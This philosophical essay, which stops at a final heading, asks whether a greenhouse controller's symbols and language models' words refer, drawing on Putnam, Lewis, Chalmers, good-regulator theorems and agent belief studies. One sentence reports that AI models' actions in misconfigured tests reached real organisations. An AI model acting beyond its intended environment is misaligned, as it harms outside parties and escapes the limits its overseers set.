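What HOT refers to depends on things outside the program, such as its thermometer and the purposes of whoever installed it. Some systems have much less outside them to give their symbols meaning. A program that has only run against a simulator has never received a reading from a real thermometer, and a language model that learns only from text has no sensors at all. The relations between words might help determine what they refer to. In a large body of text, "thermometer" has a particular pattern of relations to "heater", "degrees" and thousands of other words, and perhaps only thermometers fit that pattern.

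### Relabelling three objects

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that perception reveals only the structure of the external world, not the nature of the things in it. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that we would then know almost nothing about that world. Suppose we know only that there are three things outside us, and that some relation R holds from the first to the second and from the second to the third. In logic, a relation is a set of ordered pairs, so there is a relation that holds from a teapot to the Moon, from the Moon to a shoe, and nowhere else. The same is true of any other three things. Our supposed knowledge is therefore true of any world with enough things in it, and we learn only about their number. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, and said he had always assumed some further contact, in space and time,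 between our percepts and the events outside us.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied a similar idea to a whole language in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). For example, a small language for the greenhouse equipment might have three names, one predicate and one relation. The heater is on, the thermometer sends readings to the gateway, and the gateway sends commands to the heater. The right-hand column of the table gives each expression a different reference.

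| Expression | Intended reference | Reference after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| THERMOMETER | the thermometer | the heater |
| GATEWAY | the gateway | the thermometer |
| HEATER | the heater | the gateway |
| WARM | true of the heater | true of the gateway |
| SENDS | thermometer to gateway, gateway to heater | heater to thermometer, thermometer to gateway |

"The HEATER is WARM" is true on both interpretations. On the second, HEATER refers to the gateway, and WARM is reinterpreted so that it applies to the gateway. "Something SENDS to something WARM" is also true on both, and "The THERMOMETER is WARM" is false on both.

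Let π be the swap, so that π(thermometer) = heater, and so on. A name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and SENDS now holds from π(x) to π(y) exactly when it used to hold from x to y. So every simple sentence keeps its truth value. "Not", "and" and "every" build longer sentences out of simple ones, and π covers each object exactly once, so the longer sentences keep their truth values too.

New facts don't rule out the relabelled interpretation, in which HEATER refers to the gateway, because we can let WARM apply to the gateway exactly when the heater is warm. When the heater cools, "the HEATER is WARM" becomes false on both interpretations at the same time. So if an interpretation only has to make the right sentences true, nothing favours the intended one.

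### Natural properties and causes

David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that some things are better candidates for reference than others. Properties such as mass, which Lewis called natural, mark real similarities between things. "Being the gateway while the heater is warm" marks no such similarity. On his view, the correct interpretation makes what speakers say largely true and gives their words the most natural referents available. The relabelled WARM makes as much of what they say true as the original does, but its referent is much less natural.

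Another reply is that causal contact prevents us from freely reassigning what symbols refer to. The thermometer causes the program to update its record under THERMOMETER, and the heater doesn't, so the name can't refer to the heater.

Putnam objected that both replies are just more theory. "Words refer to what causes their use" is another sentence of the theory, and we can reinterpret "refer" and "causes" so that it is true under the relabelling. Lewis thought this missed the point, and I think he was right. He required that the referents be natural, not that any sentence about naturalness be true. The causal reply likewise appeals to causes themselves, not to the word "cause".

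Neither reply fully determines what HOT is about, because the air being above 25 °C, the thermometer reading above 25 °C and the gateway sending a 1 are about equally natural, and all three are among the causes of HOT. The replies rule out teapots and moons, but they leave the short list of candidates that philosophers already disagreed about in their theories of content.

### The brain in a vat

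In the same book, Putnam used the causal requirement against an old sceptical worry. He imagined a brain that has always been in a vat of nutrients, wired to a computer that supplies all its experiences. So that no programmer can lend the brain's words a meaning, he supposed that the machinery exists by chance and that every thinking being is in this position. His argument runs roughly as follows:

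1. A mark or sound doesn't refer to something just by resembling a word or picture for it. If an ant happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand, it hasn't depicted Churchill.
2. To refer to vats, a speaker needs the right sort of causal connection to vats.
3. The brain's uses of "vat" come from the part of the program that produces experiences as of vats. The real vat keeps the brain alive, but it supports the brain's uses of "tree" and "soup" just as much, so it can't be what "vat" in particular refers to.
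4. In the brain's language, "vat" therefore refers to vats in the simulated scene, or perhaps to the states of the computer that produce them.
5. When the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought means roughly that it is a brain in a simulated vat. This is false, since in the simulated scene it is an ordinary person.
6. The same sentence is also false for anyone who isn't in a vat. So nobody who uses it can use it truly.

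If the argument works, the brain can't describe its own situation in these words, but it doesn't follow that nobody is in that situation. Anthony Brueckner objected in 1986 that I may know my sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true without knowing which fact makes it true, because that depends on which language I speak. Thomas Nagel similarly objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that if a brain in a vat can't even think the truth about itself, its position is worse than the sceptic said.

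The argument also depends on the brain having always been in the vat. Someone whose brain was put in a vat last night would have learned the word "vat" from real vats, so if she feared she was in one, she would be right.

### Are simulated objects real?

On Putnam's account, the brain's thought "there is a tree" could be true, since "tree" refers to something in the simulation. David Chalmers develops this into a general view in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) and the book *Reality+* (2022). He holds that simulated objects are real digital objects, which are data structures in a computer with causal powers. A simulated tree can cast a simulated shadow and cause someone to see the tree. For a person who has spent her whole life in the simulation, "tree" has always referred to these objects, so most of her ordinary beliefs are true. If she discovered the simulation, she would have to revise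 her beliefs about what trees are made of, much as people did when they learned that trees consist of atoms, but her belief that there is a tree in the garden would still be true.

Chalmers supports this by arguing that physics describes things by the roles they play. An electron is whatever plays the electron role, and a sufficiently detailed simulation contains something that plays it. If a role were only a place in an abstract pattern, Newman's objection would apply, and any large enough collection of things would contain electrons. Chalmers therefore requires the structure to involve real causal relations, both among its parts and between those parts and experience.

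Chalmers and Putnam seem to disagree about whether someone in a simulation can have the true thought that she is in one. Chalmers says she can, because words like "computer" refer to things by how they are organised and not by samples from the speaker's surroundings. That seems plausible for "computer", since a simulated computer really computes, but less plausible for "vat", since a simulated vat doesn't hold any liquid.

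Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman argued in 2019 that virtual objects are fictional and that the computer's states are props in a game of make-believe. This account fits a visitor with a headset who fights a dragon for an hour, but it fits a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation less well, because she isn't pretending.

The greenhouse simulator raises a further difficulty for Chalmers's view. Suppose one simulator stores a number for the air temperature and raises it whenever the program sends the heater command, ON. That number plays some of the role of the air, so HOT could be about the number being above 25. Another simulator plays back a recorded list of 1s and 0s, which by chance could match exactly what the first simulator would have supplied. But the heater command affects nothing in the list, so nothing there plays the role of the air. On a view like Chalmers's, HOT could be true in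 the first simulator and about no temperature in the second, even though the same signals crossed the interface in both.

### Moving an agent between the simulator and the world

Suppose the program runs in the first simulator for 1,000 hours, and an engineer then connects it to the real greenhouse without changing the code. If HOT referred to the simulator's number, when does it start referring to the air?

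Philosophers have studied a human version of this case. In 1975 Putnam described Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. "Water" there refers to XYZ. In *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988), Tyler Burge considered a person who moves from Earth to Twin Earth without noticing. On her first day she calls the liquid in a glass "water" and is wrong, because her word still refers to H₂O. After years of dealing with XYZ every day, her "water" thoughts are about XYZ. There is no exact moment when this changes, and she doesn't feel it happen. Philosophers call this slow switching.

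How quickly HOT's reference switches depends on the theory. Gareth Evans proposed in 1973 that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that a speaker associates with it. Suppose the program receives one reading an hour. If it keeps every reading, the greenhouse becomes the main source only after more than 1,000 hours there. If it keeps only the last 24 readings, this takes 13 hours. The original program keeps none, so HOT would presumably switch at once. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever adapted Evans's idea to AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). In their version, the relevant information is what a system received in training, so later use may not change the reference at all. The historical version of teleosemantics also implies no switch if the programmer always meant HOT to track greenhouse air and used the simulator only as a test, because HOT was then about greenhouse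 air from the start.

In *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), Paul Boghossian considered someone who learns that slow switches happen but not when they happened to her. She can't tell by reflection alone whether yesterday's thought was about water or XYZ. Yet she seems to have forgotten nothing, so perhaps she didn't know what she was thinking at the time. Burge's answer is that "I am now thinking that water is wet" can't misidentify its own content, because the thought about water is part of it. He later added that memory can preserve yesterday's content without her having to identify it again.

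Boghossian's other worry, from 1992, is that a person who combines an old memory with a new belief may use one word for two things and draw an invalid conclusion, without being able to detect the mistake by reflection. The greenhouse program could easily make the same mistake if it also stored the temperature and calculated how much warmer it is than yesterday. Yesterday's 22 was a number in the simulator, and today's 26 is the temperature of the air. The program subtracts and gets 4, but nothing has become 4 degrees warmer. The arithmetic is correct and the variable has the same name throughout. An engineer who knows when the move took place can discard the old readings, but the program has access only to the readings.

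An agent's commands can also affect something other than what the people running a test intended. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI models' actions in misconfigured tests had reached real organisations.

### Do a language model's words refer?

A language model trained only on text learns to predict how strings of words continue. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that such a system can't learn meaning, because meaning relates words to something outside language and the system gets only the words. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

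One response is that meaning doesn't always need reference. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words, which a model can learn from text. "Justice" and "prime number" don't get their meaning from perception. The best example for their view may be "and", whose meaning seems to consist in rules such as inferring "A" from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that an electrical AND gate fits the same pattern, and its 1s and 0s could stand for high and low voltage or for bright and dim. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if its parts are already true or false sentences. This is close to Newman's point, applied to a logical word.

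Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, offer a different response. They imagine ants accidentally forming the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a student, Luke, sending the same words in a text message. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. Luke still says something false about Peano, while the ants' pattern doesn't mean anything. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano.

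A model's training text comes from the same community. The sceptic says that the model gets only form, which leaves reference open. The relabelling argument seems to confirm this. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the forms have histories, and that these can fix what the forms refer to even if the model has no access to those histories. Whether the model's own words refer then depends on whether it counts as a member of the linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen see some reason to think it does, because models use language in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have proved it.

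Ostertag (2025) argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that history alone can't determine what a word refers to. It may explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since there was no XYZ in the word's history on Earth. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since people met oxygen wherever they met water. Chemists reserve "water" for H₂O in their scientific work, but what they count as water varies from one experiment to another. To appeal to their usage, we would also need to explain how everyone else defers to exactly the right uses. The same problem arises for HOT in the greenhouse, because the air, the thermometer and the gateway are all part of the symbol's history.

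Ostertag's question about oxygen applies to human speakers as much as to models. Something must settle it for people, and a model might inherit that along with the word. So the dispute seems to be about what passing on a word requires. Saul Kripke, whose work inspired much of this tradition, thought that the receiver must intend to use a name with the same reference as the person he got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if Kripke was wrong to require them, but he doubts both. Mandelkern and Linzen think the intention would have to be very undemanding, perhaps just a general one to take part in the community's language.

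### The case that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that words have no meaning without suitable intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and thinks she is talking about that. What she said still seems false, so her intention must help to determine what "bat" meant.

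The intentions they have in mind needn't be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and it is enough that the first of these explains her choice of words. They argue that nothing similar happens in a language model:

- The model breaks text into tokens, which are often fragments of words and so don't match the units that carry meaning.
- "Bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it means the animal or the cricket bat.
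- Training teaches the model which tokens tend to follow which. The same kind of network could learn from sequences of amino acids.

They conclude that people read an "ersatz meaning" into the output by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. The pretence is often useful, and we can learn true things through it.

The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks because, although the same vector may enter the network in both cases, later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) points out that models can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and attributes such abilities to this use of context. He concludes only that models may have a derivative form of reference, inherited from human practice through language.

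Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistical patterns in the text were the same, a model would learn the same weights from English* as from English and produce the same outputs. This is Putnam's relabelling applied to whole communities instead of interpretations, and it shows that the weights alone can't determine what the words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this, because on their view the two models' words have different histories and so refer to different things, just as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth.

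Others look for meaning that doesn't depend on the model's own intentions. A photocopy of a book is meaningful although the copier intends nothing, and Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, suggest that a model's new sentences may derive their meaning similarly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a photocopy has meaning only because copying preserves the meaning of the original. They argue that a model responds to statistical patterns in its training text, not to whether anyone could understand that text, and offer the English* case as evidence. Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise another problem. If a model coined a name for something new, no earlier use could supply its reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but holds that its outputs can still have meaning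 and truth-value, and looks to the intentions behind its design to explain how.

Mandelkern and Linzen usefully separate whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything. The word "Leeds" on a departure board refers to Leeds because people set the board up to display English, even though the board has no intentions. I think a language model's words could refer in at least this derived way, much as HOT does, but that would not show that the model means anything by them.

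### Dictionaries without translations

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks text supplies more than this. His evidence includes experiments in which researchers extracted a bilingual dictionary from two models without giving them any translations. One model learns from English text and the other from, say, German. Each gives every word a vector, with nearby vectors for words used in similar ways. A third program then searches for a mapping from the English vectors to the German ones. In one method, a network proposes a mapping while a second network is trained to distinguish the mapped English vectors from the real German ones, and both improve until the second network can no longer distinguish them. The likely translation of each English word is then the German word whose vector is nearest to its mapped vector.

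Søgaard argues that matching the vectors of two languages would be impossible if the models had learned only syntax and the inferential relations between words. Since it is possible, he concludes that they have learned something about reference. He also thinks the method answers Newman's objection, because it uses a fixed measure of distance between vectors, so a match between two languages is a real discovery.

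Suppose English text about the three greenhouse objects gives us the chain THERMOMETER → GATEWAY → HEATER, and German text gives us a chain of three words that we don't know. There are six ways to pair the words, but only one preserves both arrows. Newman could always find a matching relation because he was free to choose the arrows, but here both sets are given, so we can use structure to work out which word translates which. But the two chains would have matched just as well if speakers of both languages had used the relabelled meanings from the table above, so we can't learn from the match what either language is about.

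Søgaard distinguishes weak referential semantics, which relates words to some representation of the world, from strong referential semantics, which relates them to the world itself. He claims to have evidence only for the weak kind. Some of that evidence is that language models can be matched, with very little supervision, to vision models trained on separate data. This match connects words to the world more closely than a dictionary does, but only because the images depend causally on the objects in them.

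He also argues against relying on history alone. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the right causal history, but it would be odd to say the model understood language. This is a good objection to a theory of understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's words refer.

Søgaard also rejects the view that chatbots are the only language models that refer, because people's feedback shapes them. If the feedback happened to leave a model's weights unchanged, the chatbot and the original model would be identical, yet only one would refer, which he finds absurd. But any theory that gives history a role has consequences like this, and they aren't always absurd. The greenhouse program and its copy on the technician's workbench have identical code, and it still seems right that HOT is about the air in the greenhouse and the digit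 on the workbench. Søgaard ends up with a mixed view, on which internal structure more naturally explains how words like colour terms refer, and chains of communication more naturally explain how proper names do.

### Grounding by degrees

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, propose measuring how grounded a system is for a stated task and kind of meaning, instead of asking whether it is grounded. The table lists their criteria and, roughly, their assessment of text-only models.

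| Criterion | What it asks | Text-only models |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Do the mechanisms run inside the agent (weak), and did it acquire them by learning or evolution (strong)? | strong for language, weak for claims about the world |
| Preservation | Do single words keep their intended meanings? | mostly |
| Faithfulness (correlation) | Do whole expressions get the intended meanings? | largely, on familiar kinds of text |
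| Faithfulness (origin) | Did success at the task shape the internal states? | yes for language tasks, no for tasks in the world |
| Robustness | Do small disturbances cause only small changes in meaning? | for ordinary noise, but not for adversarial prompts |
| Compositionality | Do the meanings of parts combine systematically, including in new combinations? | partly |

The test of origin has a causal part. For a mechanism M inside the agent, it asks whether

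E[Pr(success | M on) − Pr(success | M off)] ≥ η

where E is the average over the situations of interest and η is a threshold chosen in advance. If the plants survived 95% of cold nights with HOT controlling the heater and 60% with HOT disconnected, the difference would be 0.35. HOT would still fail the test as a whole, because a programmer wrote the mechanism and the program didn't learn it. For the same reason it has only weak authenticity. This resembles Taddeo and Floridi's ban on supplied meanings, but here a designer's help lowers the grade and doesn't rule the system out.

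The scheme tells us more than a verdict of "grounded" or "meaningless", since a model can do well on definitions and badly on kitchens. But much of the table is based on argument and earlier research, not a full set of measurements. The scores for preservation and faithfulness also depend on comparing the system's meanings with an intended interpretation that the evaluator has to supply. For example, with a perfect gateway and a thermometer that is right 90% of the time, HOT has an error rate of 10% if the evaluator intends it to refer to the air, and 0% if the evaluator intends the reading.

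## Does an agent that controls its environment well have to represent it?

Measuring how well HOT is grounded requires first deciding what HOT is supposed to represent, but an agent's success might make that decision unnecessary. If the greenhouse program keeps the plants at the right temperature through frost and sun, it seems that something inside it must correspond to the greenhouse. Researchers have tried to prove this since at least 1970, and their results depend heavily on what they count as a model.

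### Conant and Ashby's theorem

The theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) is much narrower than the claims they made for it. They claimed to prove that regulation requires building a model, and concluded that the brain must model its environment.

In their set-up, the system is in some state s, the regulator responds with an action r, and s and r together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy is the uncertainty H from the discussion of correlation, so an optimal regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

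For example, suppose half of all days are cold and half are hot. On a cold day, ON keeps the greenhouse mild and OFF lets in frost. On a hot day, OFF keeps it mild and ON scorches the plants. A regulator that sends OFF on every hot day, but also on 10% of cold days, keeps the greenhouse mild on 95% of days and lets in frost on 5%. The entropy of the outcome is about 0.29 bits. If the regulator always sends ON when it is cold, the entropy falls to 0.

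The proof generalises this step:

1. Suppose that in one state s, the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another.
2. We can shift probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes more unequal in probability. This always lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal.
3. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. If several actions produce that outcome, we can keep one and drop the rest.
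4. What remains is a rule that assigns one action to each state, r = h(s).

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows such a rule. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states mapped through h.

"Every good regulator" overstates the result even on this definition. If the greenhouse had two equally good heaters, a regulator could choose either one at random on cold days and do just as well, but its action would no longer be a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators exist and call them unnecessarily complex.

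The definition is also very weak. In a greenhouse so well insulated that OFF keeps it mild in any weather, the simplest optimal regulator always sends OFF. The definition counts this constant rule as a model of the weather, although the rule ignores the weather. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and argues that following a fixed rule is no real evidence of having a model. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a greenhouse that freezes every day has perfectly predictable outcomes.

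The proof leaves out the regulator's inputs, which is its most important gap for a question about interfaces. The rule h takes the state of the system itself, while the greenhouse program gets only a digit from a gateway.

### A belief map for a thermostat

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, put the interface back in and use a different idea of a model. They describe the agent and the environment as two machines that take turns:

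- The agent has an internal state m. It issues the action command(m), receives a percept p, and moves to the state remember(m, p).
- The environment has a state w. When it receives an action a, it moves to a new state w′ and returns a percept p, so that world(w, a) = (w′, p).

Both machines are deterministic. Somebody then chooses a good set G of pairs (m, w) that count as success. Because the pairs include the agent's own state, the definition covers an animal that regulates its body temperature as well as a thermostat that regulates a room.

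The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that is forward-closed, meaning that whenever the pair (m, w) is in R, the next pair is too. An agent and environment that start in R therefore stay in the good set G forever.

A belief map B assigns a set of environment states to each internal state. We interpret an agent in state m as believing that the environment is in one of the states in B(m). For this to be reasonable, the beliefs should change as a careful person's would. Someone who knows that the environment is in the set B, takes action a and receives percept p can infer that its new state is in the set

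follow(B, a, p) = {w′ : world(w, a) = (w′, p) for some w in B}

The person may forget some of this and settle for a larger set, but must not rule out a state that is still possible. So a belief map is consistent if, for every internal state m and percept p,

follow(B(m), command(m), p) ⊆ B(remember(m, p))

The greenhouse program has two internal states, HOT = 0 and HOT = 1. Suppose that the air temperature is always a whole number of degrees, that ON raises it by 1 and OFF lowers it by 1, and that the gateway then sends a 1 if the new temperature is above 25 °C. The good set contains every pair with a temperature from 24 to 27. Let B(0) = {24, 25} and B(1) = {26, 27}. There are four cases to check.

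| HOT | Believed temperature | Command | Digit received | Temperatures still possible | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 or 25 | ON | 0 | 25 | 24 or 25 |
| 0 | 24 or 25 | ON | 1 | 26 | 26 or 27 |
| 1 | 26 or 27 | OFF | 0 | 25 | 24 or 25 |
| 1 | 26 or 27 | OFF | 1 | 26 | 26 or 27 |

In the first row, ON takes 24 to 25 and 25 to 26, and only 25 would produce a 0. The new belief includes 25, so the condition holds. It also includes 24 again, which is the permitted forgetting. The other rows work the same way, so the map is consistent.

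If we pair each internal state with each temperature the map says it allows, we also get a forward-closed set, R = {(0, 24), (0, 25), (1, 26), (1, 27)}. Virgo and colleagues prove that for any set R of pairs (m, w), if B(m) contains every w for which (m, w) is in R, then B is consistent exactly when R is forward-closed. Both conditions require that if the agent's present state allows the environment's actual state, the agent's next state will allow the environment's next state.

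Their main theorem, which follows almost immediately, is that an agent is a good regulator if and only if we can interpret it as updating its beliefs consistently and always believing that its goal is met. The proof covers only deterministic systems, and they don't think it's obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance.

### Who supplies the beliefs

The thermostat has other consistent belief maps, such as B(0) = {25} and B(1) = {26}, or B(0) = {24, 25, 26} and B(1) = {25, 26, 27}. These correspond to different choices of R, and the program gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

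An observer can even interpret the beliefs as being about a different environment. In a greenhouse whose thermometer reads 10 degrees too high, the same program would hold the air between 14 and 17 °C, and we could interpret it as believing in those temperatures, with B(0) = {14, 15} and B(1) = {16, 17}. This resembles Putnam's relabelling, in that every transition still fits after the temperatures change.

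Virgo and colleagues accept this. On their view, the observer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which R explains its success. These choices have to fit the real dynamics, but beyond that, which interpretation is correct depends on something outside the system, such as its designer's intentions. On a function-based theory of content, those intentions, or a history of selection, would partly determine the content.

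The interpretation can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop with only one internal state. Its beliefs are the whole of R and never change, however complicated the door's surroundings are. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. A thermostat whose beliefs alternate between two sets is closer to the doorstop. Because the interpretation can be trivial, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator must start by building a model.

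Another limitation is that every belief the map assigns is true if the map comes from the agent's actual environment and the pair starts in R. To find a false belief, we have to keep the same map after something breaks. Suppose the air is at 26 °C, HOT is 1, and the gateway sticks at 1. The program keeps sending OFF and the air falls to 25, 24, 23 and below, but the map still assigns the program the belief that the temperature is 26 or 27.

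A careful reasoner would notice the fault within two steps. If the air was at 26 or 27 and the heater is off, a 1 means that the air is now at 26, so the next digit has to be 0. If a second 1 arrives instead, the program can't detect the contradiction, because its only memory is HOT and it has already forgotten the first 1. A program that counted consecutive 1s could detect it, but would regulate the temperature no better while the gateway worked. Good regulation therefore doesn't require the memory an agent would need to discover that its interface has failed.

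### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues set a higher standard. Their world model has to predict, for each state s and action a, the probability that the environment moves to each possible next state s′. They prove that anyone can recover such a model from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent, without looking inside it. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

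- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent observes the state fully.
- The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- There are at least two actions, and the agent always responds to the same history and goal with the same action.
- The agent accepts goals as input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach s, then reach s′ at the next step", or a choice between sequences. The number of sub-goals is its depth.
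- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The extraction works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that the greenhouse can be cold or mild, and that sending ON when it is cold makes it mild within an hour with probability q = 0.7. A questioner who doesn't know q sets up ten trials. In each trial, the agent has to get the greenhouse back to cold and send ON. The agent can satisfy either of two goals:

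- send ON as the very first command, and then have at most k of the ten trials succeed
- send OFF as the very first command, and then have more than k of them succeed

The agent can't influence how the trials turn out, so it does best by choosing the more likely result. Its first command reveals which one it chose. For k = 6, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65, so a perfect agent sends OFF. For k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it sends ON. The questioner raises k until the agent switches to ON, here at k = 7, and estimates q as (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. The questioner repeats this for every state, action and outcome to recover the whole model.

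An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. If q̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|q̂ − q| ≤ √( 2q(1 − q) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten trials need goals of depth 21. With q = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.15. With 1,000 trials it is at most about 0.015, and even if the agent achieved only half the best possible success rate, it would be at most about 0.02. An agent that sometimes manages very long tasks must therefore have learned a lot about its environment. But the guarantee is weak for rare events, because a small error can be large compared with a tiny probability. For example, a capable agent may never have learned that a gateway sticks once in 10,000 hours.

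The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the size of any transition probability can be inferred from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. It only has to know which action is best, and ON can be better than OFF whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The greenhouse program is even further from meeting the result's conditions, because it accepts no goals that a questioner could vary.

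To test the extraction, they generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and then applied a simpler version of the procedure. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
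| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The procedure worked fairly well even though all the agents failed completely at some goals and the theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about them. The test is less informative about whether agents without an explicit model acquire a hidden one, because these agents planned with an explicit model they had learned from experience. The extraction procedure had no access to that model. Beyond depth 50, most of the remaining error is probably in the agents' learned model.

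### Hidden causes

The theorem assumes that the agent fully observes the state, which removes the interface from the problem. If the state of the greenhouse is just the gateway's digit, the recovered model predicts digits. If the state includes the air temperature, the agent must already be able to see it. Either way, the theorem doesn't explain how an agent that gets only digits could represent the air. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

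*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose at random. It also weakens the requirement on how general the agent must be. So the link between competence and world models seems to hold even when some causes are hidden.

But both versions assume that the agent succeeds, which depends on its environment as well as the agent. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent merely acts consistently with its own model of the world, the same bets recover that model, whether or not it is accurate. The questioner therefore needs independent evidence of success before treating the recovered numbers as facts about the greenhouse. If two environments are observationally equivalent, meaning they give every percept the same probability whatever the agent does, that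 evidence has to come from someone who can check more than the agent's percepts.

An agent may also succeed without representing some hidden structure. In a greenhouse that never changes, it can achieve every goal perfectly without knowing whether the air temperature affects the thermometer reading at that moment or the reading affects the air, because the transition probabilities are consistent with both. The direction matters once somebody heats the thermometer with a lamp. In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it copes with enough changes of this kind.

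In these proofs, the questioner tells the agent which task or environment it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that see only their own history, so any knowledge of the environment must be in their memory. This is closer to the greenhouse, where nobody tells the program that the thermometer has moved, and the program's single digit of memory leaves almost no room to record the move.

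### Agents that disregard what they see

The theorems concern what an agent must contain if it succeeds. Real agents succeed only some of the time, and their internal states don't always follow their percepts. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that act in simulated households, where the model reads a description of its surroundings and writes its next action. In the paper's example, an agent sees a knife on a table and then goes looking for a knife. The paper reports that this kind of neglect was the main failure in unsuccessful runs on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator.

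They probed the agents' beliefs by adding a yes-or-no question to the history, such as whether the key is in the box. They then compared the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word:

belief = (score for yes − score for no, given the history) − (the same difference, given no history)

The subtraction removes any general bias toward one answer to that question. They then set the sign so that positive values meant correct beliefs and negative values meant incorrect ones.

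Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an agent had ignored a new observation in its reasoning, and probed the agent's belief at three moments in each. Before the agent acted, the belief was typically close to zero. After the action, before the result arrived, it was strongly wrong. After the agent read the result, the belief moved slightly towards the truth but stayed wrong. They call this belief inertia. Because they selected cases of neglect, we can't infer from them how often agents update correctly. When they cut the history to the last two turns, 95% of the failures persisted, so a long history wasn't the main cause.

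They then added a description of the household's true state to the history. The probed beliefs became correct, and the agents completed more tasks. This is better evidence of representation than a consistent belief map, since changing the supposed belief also changed what the agents achieved. It isn't conclusive, because the added text could have improved the actions and the probe answers separately.

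Their remedy has the agent write down what it expected to see, compare this with what it saw, and revise a short statement of its beliefs. Success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 70.8% to 79.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. It rose from 47.6% to 49.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that they prompted but did not train. The benefit doesn't seem to come just from extra thinking, since asking DeepSeek to reflect several times used more words and reached only 46.3%.

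The probe depends on an interpreter. The researchers wrote its questions and checked the answers against the agent's next piece of reasoning. The answers matched in 96% of cases where that reasoning implied "no" and 92% where it implied "yes". This is good evidence that the probe predicts the agent's later reasoning, but the researchers took for granted that "key" and "box" in that reasoning refer to the simulated key and box.

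These agents have the opposite weakness to the greenhouse program, which copies every digit and can never ignore one. In the simulated household the observations were correct, so an agent that held on to a contrary belief was always mistaken. But if the gateway were stuck, expecting the air to have cooled by now would be a good reason to doubt the digit. Wang and colleagues note that their remedy may become unstable when observations are noisy or ambiguous.

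### What success can tell us about content

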